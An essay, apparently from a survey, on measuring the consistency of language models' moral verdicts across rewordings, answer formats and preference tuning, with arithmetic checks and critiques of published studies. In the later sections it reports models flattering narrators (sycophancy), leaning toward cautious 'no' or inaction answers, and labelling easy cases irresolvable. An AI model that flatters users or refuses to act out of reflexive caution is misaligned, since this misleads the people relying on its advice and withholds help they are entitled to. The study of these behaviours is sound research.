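If the model affirms the joint duty in only 60% of conversations, it falls 20 points below the 80% minimum. However we combine its answers into sets of three, at least 20 in every 100 sets will break agglomeration. With 200 conversations per question, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The minimum falls as the number of duties grows. If each duty is affirmed 90% of the time, the minimum is 50% for five duties and zero for ten.

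Similar arithmetic detects the error in the incompatible test. A coherent judge always rejects at least one of the four claims, so its four acceptance rates add up to at most 3. If a model affirms each duty in 90% of conversations and each principle in 95%, the sum is 3.7, and the model accepts all four claims in at least 70% of the sets.

A judge can fall short of the 80% limit without being confused. Suppose a judge is 90% confident that the nurse must reach Alan and 90% confident that she must reach Beth, but says "she must" only when at least 85% confident. If the two doubts are independent, the judge is 81% confident that both duties hold (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). The judge will therefore affirm each duty in every conversation and never affirm the joint duty, which is the largest possible shortfall. An author is in a similar position if she stands by every sentence in her book but expects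 it to contain a mistake.

This judge can accept agglomeration. She can be certain that if both duties hold, the joint duty holds too, and still doubt that both hold. The sampling limit applies to judges who affirm everything that follows from what they affirm, and a judge with a confidence threshold doesn't always do that.

To allow for this, the tester can ask for the model's confidence in each claim. Someone who is 90% confident in each duty and certain of agglomeration must be at least 80% confident in the joint duty. The 80% here is a degree of confidence, not a share of conversations. A reported confidence of 81% meets this minimum, but 60% does not.

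The story can also make the doubts overlap. If the nurse made the same promise to both patients in the same words, anyone who doubts that it binds her to Alan will probably doubt that it binds her to Beth. Confidence in the joint duty should then stay close to 90%, above the judge's threshold.

Another check is to add more duties. If a judge affirms a duty only when at least 85% confident in it, and is 98% confident in each of several independent duties, the judge will affirm a joint duty to do eight of them but not nine. If a model is 98% confident in each of two such duties and still denies the joint duty, a threshold can explain the answer only if it is above 96%.

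## Rewording the same case

Two nurses can describe the same ward, the same colleague and the same missing painkillers in different words. If both ask a model whether they must report, they should get the same answer. Some philosophers reject agglomeration or "ought implies can", but paraphrase invariance is hard to dispute. On a panel of coherent judges, each judge gives the same verdict on both descriptions, so the rates must be equal:

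p(must, wording 1) = p(must, wording 2).

The difficulty is deciding whether two texts describe the same case and ask the same question. If they don't, a change of verdict may be correct.

### Which rewordings keep the meaning

A tester who wants a harmless variation might replace "should" with "must". Two sentences show why this is a mistake:

- The nurse should report her colleague, but she doesn't have to.
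- The nurse must report her colleague, but she doesn't have to.

The sentence with "should" is ordinary advice, while the sentence with "must" contradicts itself. If the two words had the same strength, swapping them could not have this effect. To check other swaps, a researcher can put each word into the same longer sentence and see whether only one version makes sense.

| Change | Example | Could it change the right verdict? |
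|---|---|---|
| Typography and synonyms | A different divider between story and question; "medication" for "painkillers" | Hardly ever, unless the word sets the strength of the duty |
| Sentence structure | "It was her colleague who took the painkillers" | Not if the facts stay the same |
| Narrator's point of view | "A nurse saw a colleague" for "I saw a colleague" | Sometimes |
| Added persuasion | "Everyone on the ward thinks I should keep quiet" | Often, because it adds evidence |
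| Instructions to the model | A request for reasons before the verdict | The case is the same, but the task may not be |

Even a small change in sentence structure can lose a fact. Rewording "her colleague took painkillers from the stock" as "painkillers went missing from the stock" leaves out the theft. Changing the narrator is riskier. A nurse who tells her own story has a stake in the answer, so a careful reader may allow for details she has left out. She is also asking for advice, whereas someone who asks about "a nurse" is asking for a judgement.

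### From question forms to flip rates

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, describe MoralChoice, an early survey that mainly varied the form of the question. They gave 28 models 1,367 short scenarios with two possible actions each, about half of them deliberately ambiguous. They asked about each scenario in several forms and compared how often a model chose each action. Their consistency measure uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average rates minus the average entropy of the separate rates. If a model chooses "report" 90% of the time under one wording and 10% under another, the average rate is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate rate has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the divergence is 0.53 bits.

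A model that picks either answer with equal probability under both wordings has a divergence of zero, so Scherrer and colleagues measured uncertainty separately. The models they tested are long out of date, but it is still essential to distinguish a model that is uncertain under both wordings from one whose answer changes with the wording.

The largest recent study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026), compares the effect of rewording a case with that of repeating it unchanged. It used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a personal conflict and readers decide who was at fault. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. Four other models, all since superseded, then judged that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or that they needed more information.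 They made 129,156 judgements of the rewritten posts. A "flip" is a verdict that differs from the majority verdict in three runs on the original post.

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three runs not unanimous) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Added persuasion | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
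| "Point of view" | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Reasons before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in the system message | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| No instructions | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55.0% |

(The system message is the part of a prompt where a developer sets a model's general behaviour. The last three rows come from a separate sample of 100 original posts.)

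Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that, in most cases, surface edits change a model's verdicts no more often than rerunning the same prompt does. Their figures support this for DeepSeek and Qwen but not for GPT-4.1, whose verdicts changed almost twice as often after surface edits as between repeated runs.

The two measures also aren't quite comparable. The repetition figure is the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous, whereas a flip is a new run that differs from the majority of those three. Suppose a model wavers between two verdicts and gives one of them with probability p. Three runs fail to agree with probability 3p(1 − p). A fourth run departs from their majority with that probability multiplied by (1 + 4p(1 − p))/3, which lies between one third and two thirds. If wavering is mostly between two verdicts, repetition alone would have flipped about 1.3% to 2.6% of GPT-4.1's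 verdicts and 4.5% to 8.9% of DeepSeek's. Surface edits therefore do seem to change a few verdicts in every hundred, at least in the other three models.

Some of those edits may have justified a different verdict. For example, one kind of surface edit removes a sentence, and in a post about body image, Gemini removed the one that gave the narrator's age, height and weight. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. But one reviewer found unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, and their 75% agreement rate implies that they both flagged only one post.

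Models flipped more often on rewritten posts when their verdicts on the original already varied. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 original posts fifteen times each and found correlations between this variation and flipping that ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped most often, and verdicts against the other party least often. The flip rates the paper prints for each verdict are safe to use only as a ranking, because together they would imply an overall rate of at least 18%, and the overall rate for rewritten posts was 12.4%.

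### Did the point of view matter?

The "point of view" figure combines two rewrites. A third-person version, which calls the narrator "the main person", flipped 27.3% of verdicts. A first-person version flipped 21.3%, even though the original posts were already in the first person, so most of the effect appeared without any change in point of view. The first-person version removed the forum's slang, changing "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" to "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?"

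The prompts around the stories also changed. The prompt for the original posts named the forum and used its labels and its question, whether the poster was "the asshole". The first-person prompt described the post as an ethical dilemma and used labels such as "At_Fault". Someone who makes a thoughtless remark can be at fault without being an asshole, so the two prompts pose different questions. The third-person prompt kept the forum's question but replaced its labels. Since changes to the instructions alone flipped more than a fifth of verdicts in the separate sample, we can't tell how much of the 24.3% comes from the narrator's perspective. A cleaner test would keep the question and labels fixed and change only "I" to "the nurse".

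When an edit adds persuasion, a changed verdict can be a sensible response rather than a sign of inconsistency. One edit had narrators admit, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", which is evidence about their character. Another added a statement that most people blamed the narrator, which raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

When narrators insisted that they had done nothing wrong, the share of verdicts against them rose by 1.9 points, which was the least expected effect. In one post, a narrator had tried to steer a girlfriend away from caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. When Gemini replaced the closing question about blame with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models changed their verdict from blaming no one to blaming the narrator. Flattery alone would have shifted verdicts in the narrator's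 favour. But the edit also removed the narrator's self-doubt, which might matter to a fair judge.

### Changes to the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva find that instructions affect verdicts more than any change to the story. Part of this effect could come from the sample, which had equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts assigned by GPT-4.1. In the full collection, 56% of verdicts blamed the other party. Verdicts of that kind are the most stable, so verdicts would probably have changed less often in the full collection.

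The 55% figure for posts without instructions is also uncertain. The models gave free-form advice, which GPT-4.1-mini sorted into the five categories. On a validation sample, it agreed with one human reader on 48% of the replies and with the other on 56%. Many of the apparent flips may therefore be sorting errors.

The sorting was much more reliable on the simpler question of whether the reply blamed the narrator. When the instructions changed, 1,715 verdicts across the 1,200 original and rewritten posts moved from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 395 moved the other way. Noise alone is unlikely to produce such an imbalance. When they weren't asked for a verdict, the models tended to offer support and practical advice.

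Extra reasoning made little difference to consistency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three versions of the instructions in 69.2% of cases with extended thinking and in 67.8% without it. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did so in 61.3% of cases, compared with 58.6% for DeepSeek V3.

These verdicts concern fault, which isn't the same as duty, and many flips only redistribute the blame. For example, a change from "narrator at fault" to "everyone at fault" still blames the narrator. Of the flips that followed changes to the story, 58% reversed whether the narrator was to blame. These reversals make up about 7% of all judgements of rewritten posts. That figure is closer to what a deontic test would count, but it still includes flips that persuasion may have justified.

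### When the format makes the choice

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested much smaller changes. They first repeated an experiment by Kazuhiro Takemoto, who had generated thousands of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. Takemoto had reported that language models shared some human preferences, such as saving people before pets. Oh and Demberg got nearly the same results when they tested LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model from Meta, on 50,000 dilemmas.

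They then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The model now chose (B) in nearly every valid answer, and its apparent moral preferences almost entirely reversed. A model that always chooses (B) should show no moral preference if the options are balanced, so they inspected the data. In about three quarters of the dilemmas with humans on one side and pets on the other, the generator had put the pets in Case 1. Age, sex, fitness, social status and the number of people were similarly unbalanced between the two cases. Consistently choosing one label therefore produced an apparent preference about whom to save.

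This is the main reason Oh and Demberg argue that previous conclusions about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld. They generated balanced dilemmas and tested eight models, including GPT-4. Two versions of the open model OLMo chose Case 2 more than 95% of the time. But LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 still showed preferences on several dimensions, though often not the ones Takemoto found. The evidence is stronger against his particular findings than against the idea that larger models have any stable preferences.

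Oh and Demberg then gave the balanced dilemmas to four open-weight models in sixteen formats. The table shows how often answers differed from those to the original prompt for some of the changes that kept the "Case" labels.

| Change | LLaMa2-7B | Mistral-7B | LLaMa3-8B | LLaMa3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double bar as a divider | 25.4% | 11.5% | 28.2% | 10.9% |
| Triple sharp as a divider | 21.7% | 12.3% | 28.5% | 11.4% |
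| "Can you respond with one word only?" | 69.0% | 8.8% | 30.2% | 11.3% |
| "Better for you" for "better for autonomous driving" | 14.5% | 10.7% | 36.0% | 13.9% |
| *Same answer in all 16 formats* | 0% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

The dividers can't affect the right answer to any moral question. "Better for you" might, because it asks about something else.

Oh and Demberg expected a robust model to change none of its answers. But they sampled the answers with some randomness and don't report how often the same prompt gets a different answer. For LLaMa3.1-70B, three unrelated edits each changed about 11% of answers, which suggests that much of the 11% might be sampling noise. The 69% for LLaMa2-7B is too large to be sampling noise, since even a model choosing between two answers at random would change only about half of them. The bottom row is also a strict standard, because a model that independently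 changed 10% of its answers in each of the other fifteen formats would give sixteen identical answers in only 21% of dilemmas.

None of this shows that the models' judgements about duty were contradictory, because a model whose judgement is that the car may take either course has to pick one arbitrarily. Oh and Demberg discarded replies such as "I cannot choose between the two cases", although they regard these as good responses in principle. When they gave the models a choice between killing people and sparing them, accuracy was high across the prompts. The models could evidently follow the instructions, so the instability has more to do with the dilemmas.

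### Comparing answers in free text

A tester who compares free-text replies needs a way to decide whether they agree. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues proposed a measure called Semantic Graph Entropy in *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave a model several paraphrases of a moral question and built a graph in which the replies are points and the links reflect how similar their meanings are. An entropy calculated from the graph summarises how well the replies agree. The method suits moral questions because it needs no correct answer. But similarity is a poor guide to contradiction. "She must report" and "she must not report" contradict each other but differ by only one word, and two replies can reach the same verdict for quite different reasons.

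Nokhiz and colleagues tried to solve this by translating replies into logical formulas. For each of four scenarios, they wrote three prompts in the style of utilitarianism, three in the style of virtue ethics and three in the style of deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties. They gave the 36 prompts to three small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and collected one reply per prompt from each. They then compared the formulas for each pair of replies with the same model, scenario and theory.

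The study reports contradiction rates of up to 78%, but that highest rate is seven of nine pairs, all from one scenario under one theory. Overall, its tables imply 19 contradictory pairs out of 108, or 18%. That count is uncertain because one worked example describes a contradiction between Llama's replies about whether to dismiss an employee, while the corresponding table records none.

In the scenario behind the 78%, a mother with late-stage dementia wakes each morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One prompt describes the lie as violating the duty to tell the truth and asks, "Is this morally correct?" Another describes telling the truth as failing to protect a vulnerable person and asks the same question. The prompts ask about opposite acts, so they aren't paraphrases. Someone who consistently supports the lie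 would answer yes to the first and no to the second.

### Can the formulas be true together?

Nokhiz and colleagues count two of Mistral's three pairs in this scenario as contradictory. Mistral's reply to the prompt about lying refers to a universal duty to tell the truth. In their translation, if there is such a duty, then □OT, where T means that the mother hears the truth and □ means "necessarily". Mistral's reply to the prompt about telling the truth is more cautious, and observes that this "may be seen as an ethical duty". The translation is

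(T and R) → ◇(OT and S),

where R means that her right to know is respected, S that people see truth-telling as a duty, and ◇ means "possibly".

Suppose the universal duty exists, so that OT holds in every possible world. The formula for the cautious reply is true if OT and S both hold in at least one possible world. Since OT holds in all of them, any world where people also see truth-telling as a duty is enough. Both formulas are then true, so an unconditional duty to tell the truth is compatible with the possibility of such a duty.

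All sixteen formulas from Mistral's three replies can also be true together. If there is no universal duty of truth, the formula about that duty is automatically true because its condition fails, and the other fifteen can be true at the same time. So no two of Mistral's replies logically contradict each other.

This may be too generous, since Mistral's reply does assert the universal duty. The cautious reply also contains the claim that putting the mother's peace and comfort first is possibly permissible. If the duty holds in every possible world, and putting her comfort first means withholding the truth, those claims conflict. But Mistral wrote only that "some may argue" for comfort, which reports an opinion. It also called for "a careful balancing act" after appealing to the universal duty, which makes the duty one consideration among others rather than a verdict on what to do.

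Llama's three replies produced three supposed contradictions out of a possible three. The conclusion of each was that the moral correctness of the choice "depends on" certain factors: motivations and consequences in one, the balance between honesty and harm in another, and motivations and the mother's needs in the third. Nokhiz and colleagues translate "depends on" as "if and only if" and treat the results as incompatible definitions of correctness. But saying that a picnic depends on the weather doesn't mean that it takes place if and only if there is weather. The replies differ in emphasis, but even under this translation they are consistent, because the formulas are all true if the choice is correct and every condition is met.

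The two GPT-OSS pairs come closest to a contradiction. In one pair, the first reply states that a strict Kantian ethic forbids any lie, and the second states that Kantian ethics can permit this lie because the mother's capacity is diminished and there is a duty to preserve her dignity. If Kantian ethics applies and both conditions hold, the lie is both forbidden and permitted. Without the assumption that Kantian ethics applies, the formulas are compatible. The other pair is contradictory only if "strict deontology" and "Kantian deontology" are also the same theory. All three GPT-OSS replies favoured the comforting lie, so at worst the model was inconsistent about Kant.

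| Model | Reported contradictory pairs | Source of the reported conflict | Verdicts in the three replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 of 3 | What Kantian ethics implies | The lie is defensible each time |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 of 3 | "Depends on" read as "if and only if" | It depends each time |
| Mistral-7B | 2 of 3 | No conflict between the formulas as written | It depends each time |

None of the seven pairs of formulas is contradictory without added assumptions, and none of the nine pairs of replies reaches opposite verdicts. The 78% therefore mostly reflects the translation into formulas and differences of emphasis. The models can still be criticised for evasiveness, since "it depends" is little help to someone at the bedside.

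### A reversal that the formulas missed

The same method can also miss a reversal in a model's answers. In the library scenario, Nokhiz and colleagues record no contradictions under the deontological prompts. Yet when a prompt described even distribution as fair, Llama replied that giving priority to the busy branches was more defensible. When a prompt described expanding only the busy branches as discrimination, Llama recommended distributing resources evenly. When a prompt called equal distribution bureaucratic, Llama favoured the busy branches again.

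These replies are logically compatible, because one policy can be "more defensible" while another is "justifiable". But they give opposite advice to a library manager who has to divide a budget, and that would concern the manager far more than a disagreement about Kant. The reversal also isn't a clean violation of paraphrase invariance, because the prompts added different arguments.

Llama also reversed its recommendation about a hospital budget. When a prompt criticised funding a screening clinic, Llama found fault with the alternative, a palliative care wing for children. When another prompt defended the clinic, Llama favoured the wing. This reversal is better evidence of inconsistency than the reason Nokhiz and colleagues give for counting the pair as contradictory. They point out that choosing the wing is described in one reply as disregarding the value of human life and in the other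 as respecting the children's dignity. Both descriptions could be true, since a director might respect the children and undervalue the adults whom the clinic would save.

A tester can avoid most of this by asking directly, after the free-text reply, whether the child may tell the mother this lie and whether the child must tell her the truth. The translation then needs only one symbol for the act, with the same meaning in every reply. In the formulas for GPT-OSS, by contrast, one symbol stands for protecting the mother from distress in one reply and for making her distress worse in another. A solver such as Z3 would treat these opposite claims as the same if it were given both sets of formulas.

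## What preference tuning does to consistency

Developers use preference tuning to make a model's answers more helpful and less harmful. Its effect on whether answers to different prompts agree is less clear, because raters usually compare only responses to the same prompt, as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes.

### Why approved answers can conflict

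A common form of preference tuning maximises the average reward for a model's answers, minus a penalty for drifting away from its earlier behaviour. If β is the weight of the penalty, and the model can adjust its answer to each prompt separately, the optimum for a yes-or-no question is

log-odds of yes after tuning = log-odds of yes before tuning + [r(yes) − r(no)]/β,

where r(yes) and r(no) are the rewards for the two answers to that question, and the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The formula has no term for any other question. In a real model, one set of weights produces all the answers, so tuning on one question can spill over to related ones, but the objective gives no reward for that.

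Tuning could still improve consistency. If raters have coherent moral views and reward answers for their verdicts, a rater who thinks the nurse must report will favour yes to "must she report?" and no to "may she stay silent?" But tuning can reward inconsistent answers when raters disagree with each other or respond to something other than the verdict. For example, the same person might approve of both "Yes, she must, because patients are at risk" and "Yes, she may, and here is how she could support her colleague" because both replies are considerate.

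Suppose raters slightly prefer "no" because it sounds careful, so that [r(yes) − r(no)]/β is −1 for both questions. If the model was undecided before tuning and answered yes half the time to each, both rates fall to 27%, and they add up to 0.54 instead of the 1 that duality requires. If the model was already confident that the nurse must report, with rates of 98% and 2%, the rates fall to 95% and just under 1%, which add up to about 0.96. The same rater preference therefore violates duality much more when the model was undecided than when it was confident.

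Preference tuning could lead a model to associate caution with the word "no" because of the questions people usually ask. The careful answer to "Can I drive after three beers?" and "Should I stop taking my medication?" is no, which also leaves things as they are. A model can't learn from examples like these whether raters are rewarding good judgement, inaction or the word itself. These three explanations can predict different answers to a question such as "May the nurse stay silent?", where "no" means that she has to act.

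This account is a hypothesis. It predicts that a pretrained model will lack the pull toward "no" and that preference tuning will add it.

### Chatbots and people on the same dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report the best-known evidence for such a pull in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They studied omission bias, which is a preference for not acting even when acting would lead to a better outcome, and yes–no bias. In the models they tested, yes–no bias was mostly a tendency to answer "no" however the question was worded.

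The first of their four studies compared 285 people from a representative US sample with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. All answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in the group problems and favoured inaction more strongly in the dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this stronger preference for inaction held whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. Simple rule-following is therefore hard to square with the result, since a strict rule-follower should act when the rule requires it.

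In the second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The omission bias persisted, and most of the models also leaned toward "no", so their advice changed with the wording. In an earlier draft, Cheung, Maier and Lieder identify GPT-4o as the exception. Both biases appeared again in the third study, which had 491 people and used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?"

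404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives some of the sizes:

| Measure | People | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between "yes" and "no" phrasings | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points |
| Chose the altruistic option when it meant acting | About half | About half |
| Chose the altruistic option when it meant not acting | About half | 99.25% |

The models showed a much stronger omission bias than people did. People were about as likely to help whether or not helping required action, whereas the models almost always helped when they could do so by doing nothing.

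The human gap of 4.6 points is an average, so individual people may still contradict themselves often. Some may lean toward "yes" and others toward "no", and these errors would cancel in the average. The comparison therefore measures a shared lean in one direction, which the caution hypothesis predicts for models.

The wording of the question also affects whether two noes are inconsistent. In one of 404 Media's examples, the question is "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" and the reversed version is "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" You must either leave or stay, so answering no to both is contradictory. But the same article also describes the Reddit pairs as questions about whether the narrator is in the wrong for doing something and whether the narrator is in the wrong for not doing it. Answering no to both of those is coherent, because it means the act is optional,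 so only the decision wording gives a fair test of yes–no bias.

### Inaction or the word "no"?

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test of omission bias, with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the question is "Will you stop your friend?" Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer yes and then no, and someone who wants the deer left alive should answer no and then yes. Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias and two yeses as action bias.

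Because the outcome of doing nothing changes between the versions, a model can't give two noes out of a steady preference for one outcome. But inaction goes with "no" in both versions, so the test can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word. Two more questions would separate them:

| Question | Wants the deer killed | Wants the deer left alive | Prefers inaction | Prefers "no" |
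|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend waiting: will you have your friend do it? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Friend waiting: will you keep your friend waiting? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Friend about to act: will you stop your friend? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Friend about to act: will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A preference for inaction also differs from the violations that duality tests look for. Many moral theories treat causing harm as morally different from allowing it. A driver who thinks it wrong to order a killing, and also wrong to overrule a friend who knows what he is doing, can answer no to both questions without contradiction. Lee and colleagues give a medical example in which a model advises going ahead with surgery that is already scheduled but advises against arranging the same surgery when it isn't. Although this looks worse because the patient's condition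 is the same, a scheduled operation is some evidence that a doctor thought it necessary. In a fair pair of questions, the default needs a stated cause, such as a clerical error.

The results varied widely between models. Google's Gemma-3-12B gave two noes in 55% of pairs and two yeses in under 1%, while Gemini-2.0-Flash gave two noes in 6% and two yeses in 23%. Random answers would give 25% of each, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. The rate of two yeses minus the rate of two noes equals the sum of the yes rates for the two questions minus 1. This difference is −0.54 for Gemma-3-12B and +0.16 for Gemini-2.0-Flash.

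These rates apply to unusually hard cases. Lee and colleagues started from 680 ambiguous scenarios in MoralChoice and had GPT-4.1-mini answer reworked versions as five kinds of moral philosopher. They kept a scenario only if each outcome had at least one role that consistently favoured it. On the selected scenarios, the eight models gave two noes in about 30% of pairs on average, compared with about 12% in a random sample of the rejected ones. This fits the nurse calculation, where the same pull caused the most inconsistency when the model was undecided.

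All eight models had already been tuned, so the study can't show where the bias came from. It does show that tuning isn't the only thing that affects how strong the bias is. Meta's chatbot versions of Llama 3.1 answered no twice in 49% of pairs at 8 billion parameters and in 11% at 70 billion. The larger model also did better in the Gemma and Qwen families, although Lee and colleagues caution that training data and tuning may also differ between sizes.

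They also tried to reduce the bias by changing the prompt. The bias fell on average when they asked the model to reason or state a moral principle before answering. It rose when they asked for a tentative answer and then the best case against it, perhaps because the model went on to defend its first answer. Some of the improvement was illusory, because the prompts that reduced double "no" answers also increased double "yes" answers.

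### Before and after tuning

The fourth study by Cheung and colleagues bears most directly on the cause. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, Meta's chatbot version, and Centaur, which other researchers made by fine-tuning the pretrained model on about ten million choices from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases.

Centaur is a useful control because its results are evidence against the idea that any fine-tuning produces the biases. The biases seem to depend on what the model is tuned on. Centaur was trained to match people's choices, and people had only a small yes–no bias, so it is not surprising that Centaur lacked a strong one.

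The pretrained model's result is harder to interpret, because a model that ignored the dilemma and answered at random would also show neither bias, just as it would satisfy the limits on answer rates. The absence of bias supports the hypothesis only to the extent that the pretrained model's answers depended on the dilemma. A tester can check this with easy cases, such as whether to push a stranger into traffic for fun, where a model that understands the format should nearly always give the same verdict.

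The comparison doesn't separate preference tuning from instruction tuning. Meta made the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 by training the pretrained model to imitate example answers and then tuning it on preferences. If the example answers were cautious, the model could have learned to favour "no" by imitation before anybody rated its answers. Maier told Dolan that aligning the model for chatbot use "induced the biases documented in our paper", and he criticised relying on people's ratings. The study's abstract states only that the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning".

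*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examines the training stages separately, though for a different inconsistency. It measures how much more probability a model gives to a rule-breaking option when it has to act than when it has to judge. This gap was already 0.015 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. Preference optimisation then shifted the model's actions by a further 0.011 toward the advantageous option, even when nothing was at stake. Both effects are small, but they show why comparing only the first and last versions of a model can make an earlier effect look like a result of preference tuning.

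The same study illustrates a problem with using pretrained models as a baseline. Its pretrained model had a gap of 0.041 on 359 scenarios and 0.024 on matched versions without any pressure to break the rule. Addressing the model as "you" was enough on its own to move it toward the rule-breaking option. Because the pretrained model received plain text and the tuned model received chat-formatted prompts, the study does not treat the two sets of figures as a validated comparison.

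Other before-and-after comparisons point in different directions:

- *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined internal activity in seven pretrained models and their tuned counterparts. The pretrained models already distinguished five kinds of moral content from ordinary social norms. In Llama 3.1 8B, tuning cut the share of cases in which the direction of this distinction was reversed from 33% to 4%.
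- *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) compared two versions of the older Llama-3-8B in simple games. The pretrained version mainly followed the order in which the prompt listed the actions. Tuning weakened the biases overall but added a new one, a pull toward whatever behaviour the prompt described as preferred.
- *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested how models weigh cultural norms against personal preferences. Tuning moved Llama, and to a lesser degree Qwen, toward allowing personal preferences, while it moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward following the culture.

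The internal evidence also comes from the Llama models, the family tested in Cheung and colleagues' fourth study, but it suggests that tuning made their moral distinctions more orderly. The two findings are compatible, because tuning can make a model represent right and wrong more consistently while also making it more likely to start its answers with "no". But anyone who claims that tuning makes models' moral judgements less coherent in general has to explain why it seems to have had the opposite effect on Llama's internal representations.

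The caution hypothesis also does not easily explain the variety among tuned models. If raters everywhere rewarded cautious "no" answers, tuned models should lean the same way. But Huang found that some recent models tend toward "yes" or toward affirming whatever the question proposes, and the models in Elkins and Chun's polarity audit departed from coherence in opposite directions. Different developers may plausibly reward different habits, but this weaker version of the hypothesis does not predict which way a given model will lean.

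A bias that first appears during preference tuning need not come from the raters. Developers usually build a separate reward model from a pretrained language model and train it to predict the ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models' scores reflect the values of the pretrained models they started from, and that enough preference data can narrow the resulting differences between reward models. If a reward model scores "no" too highly, the cause may be its pretraining data. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* also gives preliminary evidence that a non-moral choice bias can appear without fine-tuning or human feedback.

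The evidence best supports the narrow claim that, in Llama 3.1, the whole process of turning the pretrained model into a chatbot introduced or greatly strengthened both biases. It doesn't establish that preference ratings were responsible, or that the process has the same effect in other model families. To test the ratings, researchers could preference-tune two copies of the same supervised fine-tuned model. One copy would get ordinary ratings, and the other would get ratings for the same cases with half the questions reversed, so that the careful answer is "yes" as often as "no". If only the first copy develops a bias toward "no", the ratings caused it.

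### Rewarding good arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, on its own preferences between moral arguments instead of human ratings. They gave it the 156 dilemmas from classic novels that had passed the solver's check, each with an instruction to argue from one of five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then compared every pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 56 judgements per prompt. If it preferred a different argument when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie. Training then made the model more likely to write arguments like the winners.

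Like human ratings, each of these comparisons involves only one prompt, so nothing rewards the model for reaching the same verdict when a question is asked in another form. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the trained model on benchmarks it hadn't seen in training.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four chosen examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
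| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

The model "before training" was already instruction-tuned, so the table compares a tuned model with a further-tuned one and does not show what happens to a pretrained model. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also ran each version of the training only once, so their intervals show how much results vary between test items, but not between repeated training runs.

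Verdict flips fell by more than half. The model recognised ambiguity in 19.1% of the hard scenarios, up from 16.0%, so the drop didn't come from failing to notice conflicts. But the rate of moral sycophancy, which in this test means siding with the narrator whichever party tells the story, barely changed. If two flatmates each describe their argument and the model tells each that the other is to blame, its verdicts conflict in a way that matters much more than a flip caused by the order of two options.

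The last column is a reason not to read too much into the fall in flips. Four chosen worked examples in the prompt cut flips to 2.1% without any training. Four arbitrary examples cut them to 4.3%, although the model then accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of posts. Getting a model to choose the same option in either order seems easy and seems to have little to do with better moral judgement. The chosen examples also raised the number of uncontroversial scenarios the model called irresolvable from 5 to 32 out of 587.

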